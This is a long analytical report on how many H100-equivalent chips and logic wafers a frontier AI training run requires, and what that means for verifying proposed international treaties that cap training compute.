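# How many wafers it takes to build a frontier AI training cluster, and what that means for a treaty limiting compute

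## What the calculation converts, and why a treaty needs it

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers train the largest models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips working together. Because few companies can make those chips, researchers who want an international limit on AI development often propose limiting compute. States would promise that nobody on their territory trains a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP, and inspectors would check this by keeping count of the chips.

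The count can be wrong if a state makes chips without telling the inspectors. The state could then train a forbidden model on those chips while inspectors monitor all the declared ones. How worried the other parties should be depends on how many chips a forbidden run needs, and on how much silicon a factory would have to process, and for how long, to supply them. A few divisions give these quantities.

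FLOP measures the size of a training run by the number of operations it takes, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second. The chips are accelerators, finished packages that each hold one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and fast memory. Their computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, counting "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip skips no operations. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

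### No compute treaty is in force

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI training compute, and diplomacy has had more modest aims. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their earlier meetings had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, but that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The US Treasury Secretary later said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders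 agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states in November to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as a step towards a Global Dialogue in May 2027.

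Not everyone who wants slower AI development wants a compute limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law to slow the most advanced AI work, which would bind Anthropic, the company he heads, among others. He prefers thresholds on what a model can do to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt, and they concede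 that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Why inspectors would start at the factory

Satellite searches for data centres could miss a large training run spread over many small sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of which enforcement methods break down as treaty limits get stricter, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, which is room for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A single site with 100,000 H100s is far above that size. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would hold the same 100,000 chips, and each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. They therefore recommend following the chips and their supply chain, and looking for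 data centres only as a supplement.

This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It list the bottlenecks. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the supply of specialised memory.

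Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes straight from these factories into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. That search would be hard. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures they use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the remainder, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A hidden stock of that size could fill a forbidden cluster without any new wafers, so monitoring the factories would not make up for missing it in the initial search.

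The balance shifts over time, however, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, according to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, while a chip factory can keep producing for many. The notes therefore recommend tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment than on sales of chips, since a state could join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

An AI treaty that audited only TSMC's known plants would have the same weakness as the early international system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons. That system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker counts no known major failure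 of the strongest version, but also only a few known attempts to cheat it.

### From silicon to a cluster

Going from an idea for a chip to a working cluster takes six stages, and most of the terms in the calculation come from them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers the sequence.

Making a chip starts with design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia specify what the chip should do, work out the circuit logic, and use software to turn the logic into a physical layout. For a leading AI chip, this takes a year or longer. They design for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name like 7 nm or 5 nm, though these names no longer correspond to the size of any physical feature. The chip factory, or fab, supplies the design rules for its own process, so another company's fab could not use a layout made for TSMC's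 node without changes. A secret producer would need its own design or a close copy of TSMC's process.

The next step is wafer fabrication. A wafer is a disc of extremely pure silicon, 300 mm across at advanced fabs. The fab coats it with a layer of material and a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away whatever the developed pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this process with other masks and materials until the transistors are complete, then adds layers of metal wiring in much the same way. Fabrication takes hundreds of steps, and the time a wafer takes to complete them is its cycle time. A wafer start is one wafer entering this line. The fab processes the whole disc at once, however many chips it holds, so wafer starts per month are the natural measure of its capacity, and a calculation relating chips to that capacity has to count wafers.

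The finished wafers usually go to a different plant, where machines cut them into rectangular dies and test each one. Some dies fail, because a speck of contamination or a slight machine fault can ruin a circuit. IAPS defines yield as the percentage of chips that are free of defects. A better definition for counting accelerators is the share of dies that the maker can sell or use, including those in which it has switched off a faulty part. This share is higher than the IAPS figure, so using the IAPS figure in the calculation would overestimate the number of wafers a violator needs.

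A logic die cannot train a large model without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it would sit idle for lack of data. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies, which other companies make on other wafers. Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the memory on a shared base. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In the H100, it places the logic die beside six memory stacks, though the common models use only five. The memory and the base also consume wafers, which a count of logic wafers leaves out. After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the package is a finished accelerator.

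Assemblers then mount the accelerators on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. The data-centre operator puts the servers in racks and connects them to form a cluster.

### The chain of divisions

The whole conversion fits on one line:

training compute ÷ useful work per chip = chips; chips ÷ good packages per wafer = wafers; wafers ÷ monthly output, plus delays = months

Useful work per chip is the number of FLOP that one accelerator contributes to the run. It equals the chip's peak speed, times its utilisation (the share of peak speed that training uses), times the length of the run in seconds. Good packages per wafer is the number of working accelerators that one logic wafer supplies. Monthly output is the number of wafers the fab makes for this product each month, which may be a small part of its total production. The delays account for the first wafer's cycle time in the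 fab and the packaging and assembly that follow.

The calculation also works in reverse. An intelligence agency that suspects there is a fab of a certain size can work out how large a training run the fab could support after a year.

The calculations in this report use one reference case, in which a developer wants to complete a training run of 5e26 FLOP in 90 days on H100s at 40% utilisation. This takes about 162,500 H100s. Making that many requires about 3,900 logic wafers if 70% of the dies are usable.

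IAPS estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so the reference cluster amounts to between 8 and 11 percent of that year's H100 shipments. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips of the previous generation. Utilisation and yield are assumptions here, and halving either one would double the number of wafers. That number is just as sensitive to the treaty's limit. The reference run uses 500 times the 1e24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, and a run at their limit, on the same chips over the same 90 days, would need fewer than ten wafers.

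### Three routes to undeclared chips

A state that wants accelerators outside the inspectors' count could build a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant complex and large enough to make frontier AI chips is infeasible to build covertly today, and they expect that to hold for the coming years. They add that covert fabs become feasible as the treaty's limit falls. A verifier can use the wafer count to work out how small a hidden fab could be and still matter. The count is less useful for judging complexity, since a plant making ten wafers a month needs most of the same kinds of machine as one making ten thousand.

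A declared fab could also under-report its output by omitting some wafers from its records, or by logging a batch of AI chips as phone processors, which the same production lines can make. The notes on If Anyone Builds It observe that the finished products are easy to tell apart, because an AI chip has far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector who sees only the fab's paperwork can't check for these differences.

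A fab could hide chips more subtly by underreporting its yield. Suppose it achieves 70% and reports 60%. In the reference case, it could then keep about six good dies from every wafer, and after about 27,000 wafers, all properly declared, it would have enough for the whole cluster. It would still have to find memory and packaging for those dies. Detecting this requires someone inside the plant with access to test results. Yet of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking chip production and only three include fab inspections.

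In diversion, by contrast, the fab reports every wafer honestly, but finished accelerators later disappear from a lorry, a warehouse or a monitored data centre. The wafer records balance, so comparing them with the fab's capacity doesn't reveal the loss. Only the first division helps, because it shows how many missing chips would be enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

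The full conversion to wafers and months therefore helps against the first two routes, the secret fab and the under-reported one. It would still do so even if governments gave up on stopping smugglers. The notes on If Anyone Builds It describe a fallback for that case, a ban on all production of new AI chips. Smugglers would then have no new accelerators to divert, but inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to confirm that they had closed or were making only other chips.

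## Choose the amount of training compute to plan for

The conversion starts with the size of the training run in FLOP. A run ten times larger needs ten times as many chips, and so ten times as many wafers, to finish in the same time. There are two sensible choices for the size. One is the size of the largest runs that AI developers carry out today, since a state that breaks a treaty in secret will presumably want a model at least as good as theirs. The other is the size of the smallest run that the treaty forbids, which can be very different from the size of today's largest runs.

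### What the largest developers use

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, a model released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5e26 FLOP, and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, most directly by counting the operations. Training a conventional language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by both numbers gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches the model's entry in Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, a list that had reached 33 models by mid-2025.

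If a developer describes its hardware but not its model's parameter count, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 this way. Estimates based on training cost are less precise. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is consistent with anything from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP.

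For developers who reveal even less, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the other model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and predicting their compute. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model that took 1.0e24 FLOP, the prediction was 4.6 times too high.

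Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and none of the nine is a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The nine include Grok-3, the predecessor of Grok 4, at 4.6e26 FLOP. So 5e26 FLOP would be a fair round number for the largest well-supported estimate even if the Grok 4 figure turned out to be somewhat wrong.

There seem to be no published estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, probably because every estimation method now lacks data it needs. The leading companies don't disclose parameter counts or training data, and Epoch AI does not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models' scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering, so a high score is weaker evidence of how much compute went into training.

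OpenAI's one clue about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is that it was the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the generation after the H100, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The PC Gamer article's text gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, but its headline and OpenAI's president both refer to GPUs.

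Neither report gives the length of the run, so its total compute is uncertain. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 7.7e26 FLOP. A run half as long would have used less compute than Grok 4's, and one twice as long would have passed 1.5e27 FLOP. OpenAI could also have done much of the work in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast. On these assumptions, Astra's run was probably larger than the reference run, more likely by a factor of two or three than by a factor of ten.

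The long-run trend would suggest a bigger gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Extending this trend from Grok 4 gives more than 3e27 FLOP by the time Astra came out. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell chips would need over a year to do that much computation. Perhaps Grok 4 was ahead of the trend, or Astra was behind it. Either way, a target based on the frontier goes out of date quickly. PC Gamer also reported plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models, and a 90-day run on all of them would perform about 3e27 FLOP on the same assumptions.

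The hardware for much larger runs already exists. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could complete the reference run in about ten days at 40% utilisation.

### What a treaty would forbid

If negotiators agreed on a compute limit, the treaty would supply the target, with no need to guess about secretive companies. But the limits proposed so far differ by a factor of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four set limits on compute and the other four deal with verification and leave the level open.

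One of the four proposals is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Another is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which describes how to build a "pause button" for AI. The third is *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. The fourth is in Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025), who aims to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

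The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. Above the lower thresholds, Aguirre would require a licence, as would Miotti and colleagues, while Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring.

| Proposal | Run banned above (FLOP) | Run controlled above (FLOP) | Cluster speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Cluster speed controlled above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1e24 | 1e22 | no limit | 16 H100-equivalents |
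| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1e25 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 1e27 | 1e25 | 1e19 | 1e17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 1e27 | 1e25 | 1e20 | 1e18 FLOP/s |

Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban as low as 1e24 FLOP mainly because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model, and they think that setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. The threshold is just below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4e24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5e24. They also expect that, by the time any treaty takes effect, better algorithms and data will allow a run of 1e24 FLOP to produce a more capable model. The parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards.

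The same proposal separately bans post-training above 1e23 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of text. Without such a limit, a developer could keep improving an existing model, which may already have used far more than 1e24 FLOP, without starting a forbidden run.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is instead meant to bring larger clusters under inspection. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need five years to perform 1e24 FLOP, so it would be impractical to break the ban with a single cluster small enough to escape monitoring. But they would need less than three weeks to reach 1e22 FLOP, the threshold at which runs start to require approval.

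Koopmanschap and Barten list the other proposals' numbers without the reasons for them, but comparing the numbers with existing models shows how strict each proposal would be. The ban at 1e25 FLOP would stop anyone from training a model with as much compute as GPT-4, which took twice that amount, but would still allow one with as much as DeepSeek-R1. The European Union's AI Act is much milder and uses the same figure to decide which general-purpose models carry extra safety duties.

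A ban on training runs above 1e27 FLOP would stop further growth without rolling anything back, unless one of the closed 2026 models has already passed that limit. The limit is twice the estimate for Grok 4, which is the largest published for any training run. The ban fits Aguirre's aim of stopping short of AGI, assuming AGI would take a larger run than any so far. Both proposals with this ban would also require licences from 1e25 FLOP, so most of today's leading models would need one.

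Limits on speed are easier to check than limits on a run's total compute, because inspectors can look at the hardware instead of having to find out what the chips have been doing for months. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's to about 100,000. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit would need almost eight years to perform 1e27 FLOP, so a determined developer would break the speed limit long before the limit on the total. At Aguirre's limit, the same run would take nine or ten months.

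The reference run's 5e26 FLOP would be below the 1e27 ban, but its 162,500 H100s have a combined peak speed of 1.6e20 FLOP/s, which is above both speed bans. The run uses only 40% of that peak, or about 6.4e19 FLOP/s, which would satisfy Aguirre's limit if it applied to achieved speed. A treaty with a speed limit would have to specify whether it means peak or achieved speed. Peak speed is much easier to verify, because it depends only on the chips.

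Other restrictions have no FLOP threshold from which to derive a target. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose a "hardwired pause", under which factories would stop making chips capable of training and make only chips that run approved models. They argue that evaders would need hundreds of thousands of chips, for months or years, to go significantly beyond models like Astra. Secretly making even one new training chip would violate such a treaty, but a single chip would pose little threat. A verifier would have to use frontier developers' training runs to decide how many chips would be dangerous.

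### The final run and the programme behind it

When researchers give a model's training compute, they usually mean the compute for the final run, which produces the model the company releases. Before that run, the company also uses chips to experiment at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6% of this went on final training runs. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. By these estimates, all the computing for research and development cost roughly four to ten times as much as the final runs.

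The Chinese companies disclosed their computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the share spent on final training runs, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each company's released models, converted them into chip-hours and assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. These steps leave wide margins of error. For example, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, although Denain and Wu consider the lower figure an underestimate because their calculation still includes Hailuo's research costs.

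In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final training run if it went into the released model, and as research if it was an experiment. A treaty would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could declare a modest training run and classify months of reinforcement learning on the same model as something else.

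These percentages refer to spending, so they do not convert directly to FLOP. Denain and Wu note that chips stand idle more often during research, because jobs fail or researchers need time to prepare the next one, so the programme's share of FLOP would be smaller than its share of spending. Spending is still the better guide to the number of wafers, because an idle chip takes as much silicon to make as a busy one, and companies that rent chips pay for them even when they are idle. At the ratios above, a developer who needs the reference cluster for 90 days to do the final run would need it for about 400 to 940 days to do everything.

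A state that was breaking a treaty might not need all that time. It might be able to do much of the research on declared chips, because small experiments would be legal under a limit that applied only to large runs. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by also banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence, but a research ban is harder to verify than a count of chips. The state could also copy what others had learned. If copying reduces the research needed, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion.

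The final run's share of compute can also change from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model. But GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An inspector who looked only at final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was using less compute.

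One response is to limit research compute as a whole. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that plans by the forecasting group AI Futures often ask for research to stay below 20% of total compute. But a percentage can't be converted into wafers without knowing how much compute a company has in total, and it wouldn't help a verifier with a state whose secret chips were missing from that total.

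### The reference case and three other targets

The reference case counts only the final training run, because a verifier wants to know the smallest amount of undeclared production that would be enough for a violation. A state that did its experiments elsewhere would need hidden chips only for the final run. An analyst who expects a secret programme to start from nothing can multiply the chip-time by four to ten to include the experiments.

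The advantage of planning for 5e26 FLOP is that a developer has apparently already done a training run of that size. Estimates for larger runs depend on guesses about how long companies used their chips, and a limit written into a draft treaty may never become law. The figure is probably somewhat low for a frontier run at the end of 2026. If the aim is to stop a secret project from matching the latest models, a low figure is cautious, because a verifier using it would respond to a smaller number of missing chips. Under a ban at 1e24 FLOP, however, the figure would be far too high. A state could break the treaty with one five-hundredth of the reference compute, and a verifier looking for 162,500 missing chips would not notice.

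For this reason the later calculations also need targets that correspond to the proposed bans:

- 1e24 FLOP is the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues.
- 1e25 FLOP is one-fiftieth of the reference run. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above this size, and two of the other proposals would license them.
- 1e27 FLOP, the ban that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose, is twice the reference run and may be close to what the largest developers now use.

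All three keep the reference case's other assumptions, so only the number of chips changes. The largest is 1,000 times the smallest, while a benchmark-based estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.2. The choice of limit will therefore affect the wafer count far more than any improvement in estimating what companies use. Negotiators would have to revisit the limit as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

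## Convert training compute into a number of accelerators

Written out in full, the first division in the chain is:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of training)

The reference case allows 90 days for training, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it sustains 3.96e14 FLOP/s, and over 90 days it performs about 3.08e21 FLOP. A run of 5e26 FLOP therefore needs about 162,500 H100s.

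Halving the time doubles the number of chips. This table gives the count at 40% utilisation for the reference run and for the three proposed bans.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 30-day run | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 975 | 325 | 80 |
| 1e25 | 9,750 | 3,250 | 800 |
| 5e26 (reference) | 488,000 | 162,500 | 40,100 |
| 1e27 | 975,000 | 325,000 | 80,200 |

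A treaty or a rival's model sets the value in the first column. The violator chooses the chip and the length of the run, and the utilisation it achieves depends on the skill of its engineers.

### How much of the peak speed training uses

The company Reflection has published enough about its Beam model to check the formula against a real training run. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies only to the parameters that a token uses, which are 23.4 billion of Beam's 501 billion. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3e24 FLOP.

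The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips with a 16-bit peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s. At full speed, those chips would have performed 2.6e25 FLOP in that time, and the run used about 13% of that. An analyst who assumed 40% would have estimated that it used fewer than 2,000 chips.

Most of the shortfall arose during normal training, when Reflection measured 21% utilisation. The average over all training steps was 18%, because the system typically took 34 minutes after each restart to return to 90% of its normal speed. The run also lost time recovering from failures 103 times, and Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training that contributed to the final model. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%. Using 14% in the formula gives about 5,700 chips, within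 10% of the actual number.

Developers usually report the figure before that last multiplication, called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which covers only the time when training is running. An analyst who takes an MFU from a technical report should reduce it for lost time, by an amount that depends on the team. Reflection's repairs raised the productive share of time from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run.

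Other recent results are also mostly below 40%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21%, with peaks of 31%, for a much smaller model trained on up to 512 GPUs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% on about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. In Nvidia's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, 1,024 H100s sustained 3.68e14 FLOP/s per chip, or 37% of the 16-bit peak, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). But Nvidia used faster 8-bit arithmetic and forced the work to spread evenly over the experts, which a real run can't count on.

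The 40% utilisation in the reference case is thus better than typical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%, but explains that this is hard on large clusters because chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for each other as more of them share a model. A verifier looking for the smallest sufficient number of chips can still assume 40%, since lower utilisation only raises that number. At 20% the reference run needs 325,000 H100s, and at Beam's 13% it needs about 500,000. A secret project with little experience of large clusters would probably need closer to those numbers than the 162,500 needed at 40%.

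A treaty would also have to define which operations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which can add about a third to the arithmetic without improving the trained model. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 Blackwell chips in which utilisation was 26% excluding the repeated operations and 33% including them. The reference case and the usual estimates of training compute exclude these operations, but inspectors who read counters inside the chips would get a total that includes them.

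### Number formats and doubled peak speeds

The peak and the utilisation in the formula have to refer to the same number format, because a chip's peak depends on the format. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and Blackwell chips also have a faster 4-bit mode. Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark reached 37% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is 19% of its 8-bit peak. Combining the 37% with the 8-bit peak would give half the right number of chips.

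One way to avoid this is to measure every run against the 16-bit peak, whatever format it used, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does for 8-bit runs. A fast 4-bit run can then show a utilisation above 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out, so such a figure in a technical report isn't necessarily a mistake.

A more common source of error is sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Chipmakers often advertise the speed with sparsity, which is exactly twice the dense speed, but ordinary training doesn't benefit from it. *Format-Aware Fusion* divides Nvidia's figure for a whole rack by the rack's 72 chips and then halves the result, which gives 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s per chip.

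The halving is easy to apply to one chip and forget for another. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) lists a 16-bit speed of 32 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion FLOP) for a rack of 32 H100s and 108 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 24 B200s, a Blackwell model. That is 1 petaFLOP/s per H100, which is the dense figure, but 4.5 per B200, which is twice the dense figure. Using 4.5 would give about 35,700 B200s for the reference run, half the roughly 71,400 it needs.

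A violator would gain less from using fewer bits than even correct peaks suggest. In tests by Nvidia's engineers, training DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, another Blackwell chip, was only 22% faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, although the 8-bit peak is twice as high. For *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a small model, 4-bit training was about 20% faster than 16-bit. The gains are smaller than the peaks imply because developers keep the more sensitive parts of the calculation in higher precision, and because the chips spend much of their time on work other than multiplying matrices. If changing format made H100s 22% faster, the reference run would still need about 133,000 of them.

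Scher and colleagues, estimating what training runs cost, make the more optimistic assumption that chips reach 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 would then perform 990 trillion FLOP/s, and the reference run would need only 65,000 of them. Nvidia's own engineers reached well under half that speed in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, so 65,000 is better taken as a lower bound than as an estimate.

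Training in 4-bit arithmetic is new, and the gain may grow as developers learn to use it. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank IFP, found no flagship model that had trained this way by December 2025. Six months later, Nvidia reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it had pretrained a model with 55 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit numbers. It kept the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. When Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16-bit partway through, their training error differed from the original's by less than 0.4% on average. Nvidia also switched a smaller model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), to 8-bit late in training and saw no lasting improvement on tests.

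So 4-bit training seems to work, at least at the scale of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pretraining took 6.6e24 FLOP by the six-operations rule, about one seventy-fifth of the reference run. Other developers are more cautious. DeepSeek introduced 4-bit numbers in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) at the post-training stage, mainly to make the finished model run faster. 4-bit training doesn't change the reference count, because H100s have no 4-bit mode.

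### Run length and spare chips

A violator who can wait needs fewer chips. Over a full year, about 40,000 H100s could do the reference run, a quarter of the 90-day number. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029 (90% confidence interval: 2026 to 2036). According to the paper, runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

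That limit exists because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a run beyond a certain length would finish sooner if it started later. Epoch AI models this with trends in chips, algorithms and budgets. The argument is weaker for someone breaking a treaty. If the treaty has slowed progress in chips and algorithms, there is little to gain by waiting, and a two-year run on 20,000 H100s begins to look reasonable. But every extra month also gives inspectors another chance to find the cluster. I don't expect these two effects to cancel out exactly, so a verifier should calculate the one-year figure as well as the 90-day one.

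Chips also fail, so a cluster needs spares. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main job and kept the other eight as spares, which did less important work in the meantime. At that ratio, Beam's 6,144 GPUs would have occupied 96 racks holding 6,912. The same allowance would raise the reference cluster from 162,500 chips to about 183,000. The reference count excludes spares for the same reason that it assumes high utilisation.

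### Peak speeds of other accelerators

A secret cluster could use chips other than H100s. The next table lists some alternatives, with their peak speeds in trillions of dense FLOP/s and the number of each that the reference run would need at 40% of the 16-bit peak. A dash means the table gives no figure.

| Accelerator | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Logic dies | Memory | Chips for the reference run |
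|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 GB | 162,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 2 | 192 GB | 71,400 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 2 | 288 GB | 71,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 17,500 | 2 | 288 GB | – |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2 | 192 GB | 69,700 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | – | 2 | 128 GB | 214,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR and 950DT | – | 1,000 | – | 128 GB and 144 GB | – |

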